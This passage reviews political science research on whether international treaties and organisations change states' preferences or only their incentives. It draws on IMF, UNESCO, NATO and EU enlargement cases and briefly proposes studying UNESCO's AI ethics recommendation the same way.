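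Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the recommendation. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that orchestras do not need to rehearse, but those that lost their rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also avoid treaties they cannot comply with, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they chose undemanding ones.

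On this argument, the important factor is a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. In the model, c is close to zero for a shallow treaty, so almost any government will comply, even one with no outside reward and little interest in the goal.

Downs and colleagues then used a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper treaties should need more enforcement. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and as the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5%, each country must expect two periods of retaliation if it cheats. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern should hold wherever the temptation grows in this way.

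Their historical evidence is mixed but mostly supports their argument. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it already stood. The next, SALT II, would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required a lot of its members, and they broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

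Trade offers a better comparison, because its rules became more demanding over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. In the 1990s, governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization, where rulings take effect unless every member objects. If decades of contact had taught these governments to want free trade for its own sake, one might expect them to have needed less enforcement over time. But a government that had been won over might still want enforcement to restrain its partners, or to bind its own successors, as the new democracies did when they set up the European human rights court.

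The agreements that reduced nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they were deep but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This may well be right, but the argument depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol raises a similar problem. Firms and governments may have cut emissions early because they expected the treaty, in which case the early cuts were partly its effect.

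### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Governments that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, for example by refusing importers the foreign currency they need. The Fund doesn't reward governments for signing or punish them for not signing. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments comply out of concern for their reputation. A government that signs tells markets what to expect, and loses credibility if it breaks its word. After allowing for differences such as economic growth, she estimated that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

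One view is that treaties constrain states, because violations have worse consequences for a state that has signed. The alternative is that treaties screen states. If qualifying to sign takes enough effort, only governments that already intend to comply will sign, so a signature will predict compliance without causing it.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used Simmons's data to argue for screening. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, against 76% for countries that had not. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions began to fall about four years before signature, from 70% to 31%. The Fund usually urged governments to remove their restrictions first and to sign afterwards. Even decades before signing, future signatories were less likely to have restrictions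 than countries that never signed.

A researcher can adjust for growth or foreign reserves but not for a leader's private commitment to open markets, which nobody has measured. von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one for whether a country signs, one for whether signatories impose restrictions, and one for whether non-signatories do. Each equation's error term contains whatever the measured variables leave out. If hidden commitment makes a government both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, the errors in the first two equations will be negatively correlated. She estimated the correlation at −0.53. Ordinary methods mistakenly count the effects of such hidden factors as effects of the treaty. After she corrected for them, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points for countries that had lifted theirs within the past year, and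 by almost nothing for countries that had lifted theirs earlier.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can do both. Governments that sign mostly intend to comply, but some will later face a crisis they did not foresee, and concern for their reputation may then keep them compliant. In the model, a treaty might admit only governments like B and still raise r enough to keep them compliant when c rises. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that governments may remove restrictions early to make sure they can keep their promise, which would make the early change an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this point, arguing that governments building a reputation should not have fallen out of compliance after signing, as some did.

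Simmons and Hopkins also found problems in the statistics. One variable in the equation for signing marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted signature perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. They reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for hidden factors. For countries that had just lifted their restrictions, the correction lowered the estimated effect only from 13.7 points to 9.8. Much of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

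Simmons and Hopkins matched each country that signed with a similar one that did not, based on past restrictions and many other characteristics, including signs of a will to liberalise such as GATT membership and openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches. The margin of error runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be small. The comparison also leaves out about a third of the 66 signatories because they had no good match. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching cannot deal with hidden differences between countries, which were von Stein's main concern. The exchange leaves a reasonable case that signing had some effect in the first year or so, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

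A change of government is another test, because it alters what a country's leaders want while the treaty stays in force. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that Article VIII had a smaller but still significant effect after power moved from right to left. This is hard to explain if the treaty only screens, since the leaders who passed the screening had left office.

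None of this helps the constructivist account much. If Simmons is right, governments comply to protect their reputation, which is an incentive. Screening leaves more room for a change of mind, because von Stein suggests that some leaders may "convert" to the Fund's economic views about four years before they sign. The Fund consults its members every year and presses them to liberalise, so it could have helped convert them even if the signature added nothing. But we cannot tell from the data whether that happened, or whether such leaders changed their aims or only their beliefs about how economies work.

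Screening also depends on how much joining demands of leaders. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor describe a rival view in which leaders sign agreements they expect to break, hoping to profit from the promise. If signing demands almost nothing, little keeps such leaders out.

The size of the selection effect probably differs between treaties. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* summarises a 2013 study that estimated how likely each country was to join a treaty from its record of joining others, much as political scientists infer legislators' views from their votes. After the study adjusted for this likelihood, ratifying the UN convention on discrimination against women appears to have improved women's political, economic and social rights. Ratifying the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights had no clear effect on torture or unlawful killings.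 This may be because outsiders can check a country's laws on women's rights more easily than what happens in its police cells. If so, the difference suggests that treaties work through incentives, though governments may also find it easier to change a law than to control their police.

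## Case studies of officials being taught new interests

Treaty records show which governments signed and which complied, but not what persuaded people inside a ministry. Researchers try to work that out in case studies, using memos, draft laws and interviews. The best-known case study is about the government offices that plan national science.

### Why states set up science councils

Finnemore (1993), in *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms*, asked why states across the world had recently created state bodies to make or coordinate national science policy. To count these bodies, she started from a series of directories that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began publishing in the 1960s, but she refined its definitions.

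Finnemore found that the pattern of states adopting science councils did not match their number of research scientists, research spending, income per head or military spending. If states set up these councils once they had enough science to coordinate, they should have done so at roughly similar stages of development.

The Congo set up its national research council in 1963, when it reported nine research scientists. It is unlikely that so few scientists needed a national council to coordinate them. The country spent 0.11% of its GDP on research and 2.04% of national product on its military, and its GDP per head was $253. Cameroon followed in 1965 with eighty research scientists, research spending of 0.16% of GDP and a GDP per head of $334.

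These measures miss one reason a poor country might want a council. Davis (1983), in *L'UNESCO et la promotion des politiques scientifiques nationales en Afrique sub-saharienne, 1960-1979*, studied the same programme in Africa and found that France still controlled most of the research institutes in its former colonies. UNESCO's advisers recommended national science policies there partly so that governments could monitor French research and eventually steer it towards their own priorities. A government with very few scientists of its own might reasonably want that. Finnemore's comparison rules out the need to manage a large national research effort, but not the need to oversee foreign research.

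### What UNESCO's staff did

UNESCO's natural sciences department at first mainly served scientists rather than teaching governments. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, and Joseph Needham, the department's first head, saw science as an activity that crossed borders. The department supported scientists' international unions and opened field offices abroad. Christensen (2021), in *Fostering a Love of Truth*, notes that these offices later became important bases for promoting science policy in developing countries.

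During the 1950s, UNESCO's staff surveyed existing research councils. In 1961 Pierre Auger, who had succeeded Needham, published a report on trends in research. UNESCO then routinely cited this report as the basis for its work on science policy. The organisation set up a special unit, held regional conferences and sent out consultants. Finnemore lists fifteen countries where it completed or began missions to establish a science policy body, from Algeria and Iran to Venezuela and Zambia. In others, such as Indonesia and Nepal, it helped reorganise the government's existing body.

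The Lebanese case shows how closely UNESCO could be involved. In 1961 Yvan de Hemptinne, a UNESCO official, reported on Lebanese science and proposed an elaborate three-tier council, which his superiors made him simplify. The director-general, René Maheu, took a personal interest and wrote that the project had "great value as an example". Lebanon's National Scientific Commission produced its own draft law that November. UNESCO sent back comments, and in February 1962 its staff combined the Lebanese draft with de Hemptinne's. De Hemptinne's legislation specified that the council should receive at least 1% of the state's budget.

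Lebanon passed a law creating the council in the same year. According to the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, the council is still the country's central institution for science policy. It also funds and carries out research, a Lebanese adaptation of UNESCO's standard model, which gave planning, funding and research to separate levels of institution. The council's survival is only weak evidence that anyone internalised UNESCO's aims, since governments rarely close an office that has staff and a legal mandate.

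In East Africa, UNESCO's consultants found much less enthusiasm. One of them, I. C. Koupalov-Yaropolk, reported in 1967 that the draft constitution of Tanzania's research council had been lying in the Ministry of Agriculture for about fourteen months. He concluded that few people really wanted the council, or that those who did had too little influence. Kenya created no national body until 1977 because, it said, an existing East African one gave it the same benefits.

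Koupalov-Yaropolk's report is valuable because a consultant had little reason to invent indifference to his own project. If hardly anyone in Tanzania was asking for a council, Moravcsik's domestic theory of preferences has trouble explaining the case, for the same reason it has trouble explaining the later spread of women's suffrage. Finnemore also found that where local officials did write the legislation, nearly all their drafts cited UNESCO's regional conferences as the prompt, and most largely followed the conferences' recommendations. She concluded that UNESCO had taught states to value science policy bodies and to see coordinating science as a proper, even necessary, task for a state.

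This conclusion combines a claim about states' beliefs with a further claim about their identity. UNESCO promoted science policy as nearly a prerequisite for economic development, and a minister who already wanted development and accepted this had changed only her beliefs. The claim about identity is that states came to see coordinating science as part of their role. Finnemore's evidence that UNESCO was the source of the idea is strong, but it doesn't show how deeply governments absorbed it.

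### Other explanations of the UNESCO case

Governments may simply have copied each other. Finnemore partly accepts this, comparing the later adopters to American cities that reformed their administrations around 1900 because, by then, everyone thought a modern city should. But Latin American governments had few models to copy, since only Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had science policy bodies when UNESCO began holding its regional meetings. National drafts also refer to UNESCO's conferences, which suggests that the influence came from the organisation rather than from neighbours. However, officials could also have learned about their neighbours' plans at these conferences, so the drafts are not enough to fully separate teaching from imitation.

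Prestige is a more serious rival explanation. Many of these states had just become independent, and Davis argues that UNESCO promoted science policy as a mark of sovereignty. At a conference in Lagos in 1964, a senior UNESCO official told African governments that political independence without scientific knowledge was as contradictory as a vegetarian tiger. States with only a handful of researchers asked for help. A government that wanted a council for show would be expected to set one up and then neglect it, and Davis found that many of the African councils existed only on paper. The councils that did more, such as those in Senegal and Nigeria, had firm support from someone powerful at home.

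Finnemore recorded when states created science councils, but these dates do not show whether the councils did any work. Her evidence therefore fits what Goodman and Jinks call acculturation at least as well as it fits persuasion. Even if states created councils for prestige, UNESCO would still have played an important part, because a council could bring prestige only once people had come to see it as something a proper state has.

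Hope of aid is harder to dismiss as a motive than Finnemore's account suggests. UNESCO had little money, and Davis agrees that it could act only by persuasion, but its consultants mentioned the money that other donors had. According to one mission report to an African government, outside contributions could grow if the government's science policy set out clear objectives. When former French colonies applied to multilateral donors, the donors replied that the applicants' procedures for planning and financing research were inadequate. Senegal and the Ivory Coast, the two African states that had adopted UNESCO's computerised methods for managing research by the end of 1979, both did so with help from the UN Development Programme. UNESCO may therefore have taught some governments what donors wanted to see, which would have changed their beliefs about incentives but not their preferences.

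If governments wanted science councils because they believed the councils would bring development, disappointing results should have weakened their demand. According to Davis, the councils did not have the expected effect on African economies, yet African requests for UNESCO's help continued fairly steadily from 1963 to 1979. This suggests that governments had some other reason to want them, such as prestige, aid or a conviction that states should plan science. But governments may not have known how poor the results were. UNESCO judged its programme by the organisational changes that followed its missions, and seldom examined whether the new bodies worked.

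UNESCO's staff also had something to gain. Littoz-Monnet's *Production and uses of expertise by international bureaucracies* describes how secretariats use expert knowledge to secure their position and expand into new fields. Davis's account of UNESCO fits this pattern. Seventeen African states joined in 1960, which gave the organisation a new clientele. Soon afterwards, some governments proposed a separate UN agency for science and technology. Maheu argued that UNESCO could do the job, and its science budget rose by half.

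UNESCO's self-interest explains why it wanted to teach governments, but not why they accepted what it taught. Finnemore and Sikkink use the term "strategic social construction" for rational efforts to change what other people want, and a secretariat pursuing a bigger budget may well engage in it. Self-interest matters more as a reason to be cautious about the evidence. Finnemore worked in UNESCO's archives in Paris, which held officials' accounts of their own importance. She acknowledges that this could bias the story in UNESCO's favour and that records in a range of national capitals would have been better.

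In 1962 the American representative on UNESCO's board opposed the activities planned for its science policy programme because the OECD already had a similar programme, and the British and French representatives had doubts about expanding scientific assistance. The Soviet Union and the developing countries were in favour. These positions do not fit well with the view, which Christensen attributes to some historians, that UNESCO's science work was part of a Western campaign for influence during the Cold War.

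Finnemore's later book, *National Interests in International Society* (1996), adds the Red Cross and the World Bank to the UNESCO case. The Red Cross persuaded governments to accept limits on how they fought, beginning with the Geneva Convention of 1864 on the treatment of wounded soldiers. This is a hard case for constructivists because governments have most reason to put their own advantage first in wartime. At the World Bank, Robert McNamara, who became president in 1968, made reducing poverty a central aim of lending. Until then, the Bank and its borrowers had mostly equated development with economic growth. Finnemore argues that the Bank's new aim spread to governments. However, the Bank lends large sums, so borrowers may have begun to talk about poverty only to get loans. UNESCO is the better test because it has little money to offer governments.

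### Chinese diplomats and arms control

The states most willing to learn from UNESCO were weak and had new governments, but Johnston studied a powerful one, China, between 1980 and 2000. He focused on security, where governments guard their independence closely. He followed Chinese diplomats in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the test-ban negotiations, the convention that restricts conventional weapons such as landmines, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments in Asia and the Pacific discuss security. He concluded that as Chinese officials had more contact with these bodies, they accepted commitments that were more cooperative and more self-constraining.

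Johnston proposed in his earlier article that researchers look for several signs together, because changes in interests are hard to see. The forum should be one where persuasion is likely. After joining, officials should begin to argue in ways that reflect its norms, and policy should then move in the same direction. Finally, no threat or side payment should explain the change.

The forums differed in how they influenced China. In the Conference on Disarmament, China was a newcomer with few specialists, and Johnston found that its delegation learned largely by copying how others worked. China had much more to lose from the test ban. It had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban would make it hard to catch up. It still signed in 1996. Johnston explains this mainly by social influence, since China did not want to be seen blocking a treaty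 that most of the world supported. This challenges the view that only material rewards move great powers, but it is still a change in incentives.

His best candidate for persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, which works by consensus and cannot punish anyone. Chinese officials joined it in 1994, suspecting that other members would use it to pressure China. By the end of the decade, the officials who dealt with it had begun to defend multilateral security talks as good for China and for the region. Because there was no material pressure inside the forum, rewards are a less plausible explanation for this change.

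But the officials may have changed their minds about the forum rather than about security. Someone who fears a trap but finds none in five years of attending has good reason to become friendlier. Careers also matter, because arms control created jobs for specialists, and in 1997 China's foreign ministry set up a department devoted to it. A diplomat in such a department may argue for more negotiations out of conviction or because negotiating is the department's job. Either way, the department strengthens the side that favours cooperation, much as joining a trade institution strengthens exporters. Side payments are also hard to rule out for Chinese policy as a whole, because China was bargaining with the United States over nuclear and missile exports during the same years.

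### NATO's lessons for Central and Eastern Europe

After the Cold War, NATO set out to teach former communist countries how a democracy should run its armed forces. *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization?* (Gheciu 2005) studies this effort in the Czech Republic and Romania. The 2007 book version of the article lists the main lessons, including civilian defence ministries that oversee the military, openness about defence policies and budgets, and a clear division of powers over security. NATO also promoted norms of conduct abroad, such as the peaceful settlement of disputes.

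Gheciu argues that NATO relied heavily on teaching and persuasion, and that teaching came first. Once officials had learned to describe security in NATO's terms, NATO representatives could appeal to those terms when arguing for a particular reform. For this to succeed, she argues, both sides had to accept that one was the teacher and the other the student, they had to meet systematically, and the students had to identify with the Western community that NATO claimed to represent. Where these conditions held, she finds that NATO often changed how officials defined their country's identity and interests, as well as what they did.

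The condition about identification limits what Gheciu's cases can show. If Czech and Romanian officials already thought of their countries as belonging to the West, NATO did not have to give them that identity, only to teach them what Western countries do with their armies, and much of this was practical instruction. An official who wants a normal Western defence ministry but has never seen one needs information more than a change of values. Gheciu's claim about identity would be stronger if NATO had won over officials who did not care about belonging to the West.

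Both countries also wanted to join NATO, so their officials had a strong reason to follow its teaching. The book that contains Gheciu's chapter *NATO’s Socialization Practices in the Post–Cold War Period* lists interviews from 1999 and 2000. This timing is useful because the Czech Republic joined in March 1999, while Romania did not join until 2004. After March 1999, NATO could no longer refuse the Czechs entry, and it has no procedure for expelling a member. A Czech reform begun after that date is therefore better evidence of conviction than a Romanian reform begun at the same time. The Czech government still had reasons to please its new allies, including its reputation among them.

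By contrast, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy* (2001) that the first new members were committed to democracy anyway, and that NATO had tolerated military coups in existing members such as Turkey. His first point describes a selection effect of the kind von Stein found in the IMF treaty. Reiter's argument is a strong objection to the idea that NATO made these countries democratic, but a weaker one to Gheciu's narrower claims, because a country can be firmly democratic and still have generals who write the defence budget without civilian scrutiny.

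### How far to trust the method

Researchers call this kind of work process tracing because it follows events step by step from a supposed cause to its effect. It can reveal details that adoption statistics cannot. A graph of new science councils, for example, would not show that UNESCO's staff had merged two drafts of a Lebanese law. Process tracing can also show that an explanation is wrong. Finnemore's account of Lebanon would have been refuted if the Lebanese draft had come first and de Hemptinne had only copied it.

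Process tracing is much weaker at the last step, inferring what people wanted from what they did. Officials rarely write down that they supported a policy to please a donor. In interviews, they have reason to say that good arguments convinced them, since this is more flattering than giving in to pressure. Some may misremember. A Romanian official who hoped the country would join NATO had a further reason to sound convinced, because the interviewer's work might reach Brussels. Johnston's rule helps by requiring a change in policy as well as language, but incentives can change both.

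Outsiders also have trouble checking the sources. Davis read about 45 UNESCO mission reports but had to agree not to quote most of them directly. Later researchers have tried to avoid some of these problems by giving many officials the same survey questions and comparing newcomers with those who have served longer.

Case studies also tend to concern places where something changed. Scholars who want to know how persuasion works naturally choose forums where it seems to have happened, so they learn little about how often it fails. Finnemore's study is less open to this criticism because she compared adoption across many countries before turning to particular missions. The delays in Tanzania and the empty councils that Davis found also help to correct this bias. They suggest that UNESCO was quite good at getting governments to adopt an institution but much less good at getting them to use it.

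### The same test for AI ethics

UNESCO is now trying to teach governments about AI. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and the organisation helps governments assess how ready they are to carry it out. In these assessments, as in the science policy missions of the 1960s, outside experts and local officials examine a country's laws and institutions and suggest what is missing.

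Finnemore's method could be applied to AI ethics fairly easily. A researcher could record when each country created an AI ethics body or strategy, and compare the dates with its number of AI researchers and firms, how widely its people use AI, and its income per head. If countries with hardly any AI industry acted soon after an assessment, while similar countries without an assessment did not, need would be a poor explanation for their actions. The wording of national strategies could show whether officials had drawn on the Recommendation, just as the Lagos conference's recommendations appeared in African laws.

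UNESCO's influence would be harder to establish for AI policy than for science policy. In the 1960s the OECD helped only its own members with science policy, so for years developing countries had no other international agency to turn to. Today a ministry drafting an AI strategy can also borrow from the OECD's 2019 AI principles or the European Union's AI Act. Governments that agree to an assessment may also have been planning to act already. Besides a body's founding date, a researcher would need to find out whether it has staff and a budget, and whether it has ever made a ministry change or abandon an AI system.

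## Rewards and persuasion in the enlargement of the European Union

UNESCO had little except arguments to offer, while NATO taught officials whose governments also wanted to join it, so neither case allows a comparison between argument alone and argument combined with a reward. The eastern enlargement of the European Union (EU) comes much closer. Twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist, joined in 2004 and 2007, and three European bodies had pressed candidates to reform during the 1990s.

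The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which tries to prevent conflict, could not use membership as a reward because these countries already belonged to it. It sent its High Commissioner on National Minorities, Max van der Stoel, to try to persuade ministers. The Council of Europe, a separate body from the EU that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, could refuse to admit applicants. The EU had the most to offer, including subsidies and votes on its laws. The Council and the EU sometimes made membership depend on a particular law and sometimes only argued for one. The prospect of membership stopped being an incentive once a country joined.

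The setting favoured persuasion. The governments were new, wanted to belong to the group that was trying to persuade them, and met its officials often. Kelley (2004) points out in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* that theories of socialisation predict success in such a setting. The comparison is still not an experiment, because the European bodies chose where to attach conditions.

### The external incentives model

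Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier developed the main rationalist account of enlargement. In their external incentives model, the EU sets conditions and offers a reward, and a government accepts if it values the reward more than what it would lose by complying. If the government refuses, the EU usually just withholds the reward.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, list what should make an offer of rewards for reform work. The reward should be large and come soon. The conditions should be clear, since vague ones lead governments to delay or to take the wrong measures. The EU must also be credible, meaning that candidates must believe it will admit them if they comply and refuse them if they do not. The domestic costs must not be too high, since a government may fear losing office, other institutions may be able to block the reform, or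 the civil service may be unable to carry it out.

They state the model in words, but a formula shows why credibility matters so much. Let R be the value of membership, t the number of years until accession, and δ the present value of a payoff of 1 next year. Let a be the chance of admission if the government complies and b the chance if it does not. The incentive to comply is then

(a − b) × δᵗ × R.

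Suppose R is 20, accession is five years away and δ is 0.8. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the incentive is about 5.2. If the EU is so eager to enlarge that b rises to 0.6, the incentive drops to about 2.0, even though membership is still worth 20. It drops by the same amount if b stays at 0.1 but the candidate comes to doubt the EU's promise, so that a falls to 0.4.

The model has two main alternatives. In the social learning model, governments adopt EU rules because they accept the EU's authority and find the rules legitimate. In the lesson-drawing model, a government copies a rule without pressure from the EU, typically because it expects the rule to solve a problem at home. Lesson-drawing of this kind changes only beliefs, while social learning could change either beliefs or preferences. So even if the social learning model best explained why candidates adopted EU rules, that would not show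 that their preferences had changed.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, report case studies from a joint research project covering many policy areas and countries. They conclude that external incentives best explain why candidates adopted EU rules. Before the EU offered membership, candidates had adopted its rules only selectively. Rival explanations applied mostly where the EU had not made membership conditional on a rule.

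The records of later candidates also fit the model. Turkey reformed quickly after the EU recognised it as a candidate in 1999, and it began accession negotiations in 2005. Then several member states made clear that they might never admit it, and its democratic record worsened. Macedonia's record also worsened after Greece blocked its negotiations over the country's name. The EU got further with Croatia, which cooperated with the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal when the EU made the start of negotiations depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina. Turkey's government also had domestic reasons to change course, however, because it had gained from early reforms that weakened the old state establishment and had less to gain from later ones.

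### Sixty-four decisions about minorities

Kelley made the most direct comparison of rewards with persuasion in a study of policy on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania from 1991 to 1999. She divided this period into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 people, including politicians on all sides. For each case she judged whether the resulting law was compatible, partly compatible or incompatible with international standards.

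She counted a case as conditionality only if a European body had explicitly linked the issue to membership. Her other category, socialisation-based methods, covers persuasion, praise and shaming without any concrete reward. This includes social influence, which works through incentives, so her comparison does not fully separate changing incentives from changing minds.

European bodies used only these softer methods in 25 cases and obtained a compatible law in two (8%). They added conditionality in 19 cases and obtained compatible laws in almost three-quarters. Where nobody intervened, the results were hardly worse than with the softer methods alone.

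The European bodies intervened more often where domestic opposition was strong, so these figures do not appear to come from saving conditions for easy cases. Using a statistical model to hold opposition constant, Kelley estimated that under strong opposition the chance of a compatible law was 3% with softer methods alone and 57% with conditionality. The second estimate is close to the raw record, in which conditionality changed policy in seven of twelve such cases. Both estimates are rough because there are so few cases, but the gap between them is very large.

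In Latvia, about 700,000 people, mostly Russian speakers, had no citizenship after independence. In June 1994 parliament passed a law that would have let only about 2,000 of them a year become citizens. The Council of Europe had told a Latvian delegation that this quota would keep Latvia out of the Council. The prime minister, Valdis Birkavs, asked the president to send the law back, and within weeks parliament had dropped the quota. Parliament kept the remaining restrictions, despite several more years of advice, until the EU linked them to membership in the late 1990s.

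The OSCE had argued since 1992 that stateless children in Estonia should be able to become citizens, but the government still refused in the spring of 1997. That July, an EU report on the candidates raised the issue. In December, a few days before EU leaders chose whom to invite to negotiations, the government agreed to an amendment. Parliament passed it a year later, shortly after another critical EU report.

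The Slovak case is better evidence that deputies changed their votes without changing their opinions. The governing coalition twice passed amendments that would have let it jail people for organising "subversive" rallies, and the president returned them both times. A third attempt failed in February 1997 when some government deputies defected. Only a few months had passed since the previous vote, there had been little attempt to persuade deputies in between, and the text was already milder than the first version. By then the EU had tied the issue to membership and was preparing its report on the candidate countries.

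Romania's experience shows that reforms could stall when the reward came first. When the Council of Europe invited Romania to join in 1993, it also called on the country to pass a law on minorities as soon as possible. Once Romania was a member, visits and formal criticism produced little except further promises. The government formally allied itself with nationalist parties in January 1995 and never passed the law.

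### What persuasion contributed

Kelley acknowledges that she measured laws rather than beliefs. If van der Stoel had convinced only a third of Estonia's parliament that stateless children deserved citizenship, the law would have stayed the same and Kelley would have recorded a failure. The 8% therefore shows how seldom persuasion won a vote, but doesn't measure how often it changed legislators' minds.

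Persuasion could also have helped conditionality work. The European bodies always argued their case when they used conditionality, so nobody knows how well it would have worked by itself. Kelley answers that softer methods often failed for years until someone mentioned membership. But the same sequence would occur if argument had slowly won over a minority of deputies and the prospect of membership had then persuaded enough others to pass the measure. Her stronger evidence is that concessions tended to come just before EU summits and reports.

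Politicians' statements also point to incentives. Latvia's prime minister in 1998, Guntars Krasts, said there was "no other way to get a positive progress report from the EU". His Slovak counterpart, Mikuláš Dzurinda, came close to apologising for a law on minority languages. Some interviewees told Kelley that politicians listened politely to van der Stoel and mocked his suggestions after he left. Politicians have a motive to blame Brussels for unpopular laws they privately support, but Kelley found hardly any who defended the changes as right.

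Persuasion clearly mattered in shaping the content of the laws. European advisers helped devise the system that replaced Latvia's quota. The EU seldom dictated wording and relied on the OSCE and the Council of Europe to identify problems and judge whether a new law was good enough. A government that wanted to join often knew only that it had to do something about citizenship, and the people who had failed to persuade it could tell it which changes to make.

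The review article *Inspiration, Coalition, and Substitution* (2006) objects to treating foreign and domestic influences as rival explanations. It argues that outsiders do best when they strengthen local politicians who already agree with them, win over others and keep opponents from blocking reform. In Slovakia, for example, Hungarian parties joined the government in 1998, partly because of Western influence, and helped to restore bilingual school certificates. These parties had always wanted the certificates, and the state's policy changed because they had gained power.

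None of the four countries had reversed the changes when Kelley published her study in 2004. She did not take this as strong evidence of internalisation, because the EU had monitored the countries throughout and Romania was still waiting to join.

### Market law after accession

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance to decline once the EU could no longer withhold membership. Much of what candidates had adopted was superficial, and the two scholars thought governments might stop carrying it out or even reverse it.

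This was wrong for the law of the single market, which governs trade and competition within the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a government a formal warning called a reasoned opinion before taking it to court for breaking EU law. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compare the average number of these warnings each country received per year from 2008 to 2015. Most of the new members received fewer than most of the old ones, with Poland as the main exception.

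One possible reason is decoupling, in which the new members might have promptly copied EU directives into national law and then ignored them. But the warnings also cover failures to apply the law, and studies of how countries apply particular directives have not found the new members generally worse at this.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's own explanation relies on credible sanctions. In market law, the Commission can act without asking the other governments, and the EU's Court of Justice can impose fines. This helps explain why new members have complied with market law better than with democratic standards. However, it cannot explain why they comply better than the old members, who face the same court and fines. The fines are also a much weaker threat than exclusion from the EU, so compliance should still have fallen after accession. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier acknowledge that the record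 is puzzling for their model.

Reputation may be part of the explanation. Small states have more to lose from a bad reputation, which fits Poland's poor record and the good records of several smaller members. But some of the old members are small too.

Another explanation is lock-in, meaning that the institutions governments built to win membership remained after they joined. Candidates set up special offices to manage thousands of pages of EU law, track deadlines and coordinate ministries. A study by Sedelmeier found, with some qualifications, that the new members with more sophisticated arrangements complied better after accession, although their civil services were generally less efficient than those of the old members. Lock-in can therefore explain a difference in compliance that fines cannot. An office whose job is to meet EU deadlines will keep meeting them whether or not the prime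 minister cares about the single market. Lock-in requires no change of preferences, although the civil servants in these offices may come to value the task.

The same comparison is a problem for the simplest version of social learning. If contact with the EU taught governments to respect its law, the founding members should be the most obedient, because they have had decades more contact. A more plausible version is that the new members had just been through years of annual inspections and learned that good Europeans obey, while older members had learned how much they could disobey without consequences. The warnings cannot be used to distinguish this explanation from lock-in. Social learning may be easier to detect where no court can impose a fine, for instance in speeches on foreign policy.

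### Hungary and Poland

Early studies found no decline in democratic standards after accession, but from 2010 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the checks on its own power, and from 2015 the Law and Justice party (PiS) did the same in Poland. In 2017–18 PiS gave politicians most of the say over who sits on the council that nominates Polish judges. Judges had previously chosen most of its members. Poland's Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights both found that the new council was not independent, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026).

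The EU's main sanction against members that violated democratic standards was Article 7 of its founding treaty, which lets it suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote. All the other governments must first agree that there has been a serious and persistent breach, so two offenders can protect each other. The external incentives model correctly predicts that this threat would achieve little. It also predicts that governments will resist hardest where reform endangers their hold on power. When Hungary forced judges into early retirement, it broke ordinary EU law as well as democratic standards, so the Commission could take it to court. The government complied, but largely by compensating the judges instead of reinstating them.

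The model is less useful for explaining why the decline began in these two countries, or when. Both lost the incentive of membership when they joined in 2004, but the decline began six years later in one and eleven years later in the other, each time after an election brought a different party to power. The loss of the incentive probably does more to explain why the EU could not stop these governments than why they acted as they did.

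In December 2022 the EU tried a more credible threat. Member governments suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funding under a new rule that does not require unanimity. Orbán's government responded with partial reforms. A year later the Commission accepted Hungary's changes to its courts and released other money, about €10.2 billion according to Wahl's *AG: The Commission Was Not Allowed to Release Funds for Hungary* (2026). In December 2024, however, the Commission found that a further Hungarian law did too little about conflicts of interest on the boards of the trusts that ran many universities. Partial reform is roughly what the model would predict from a government that wanted the money but also wanted to keep control of the country.

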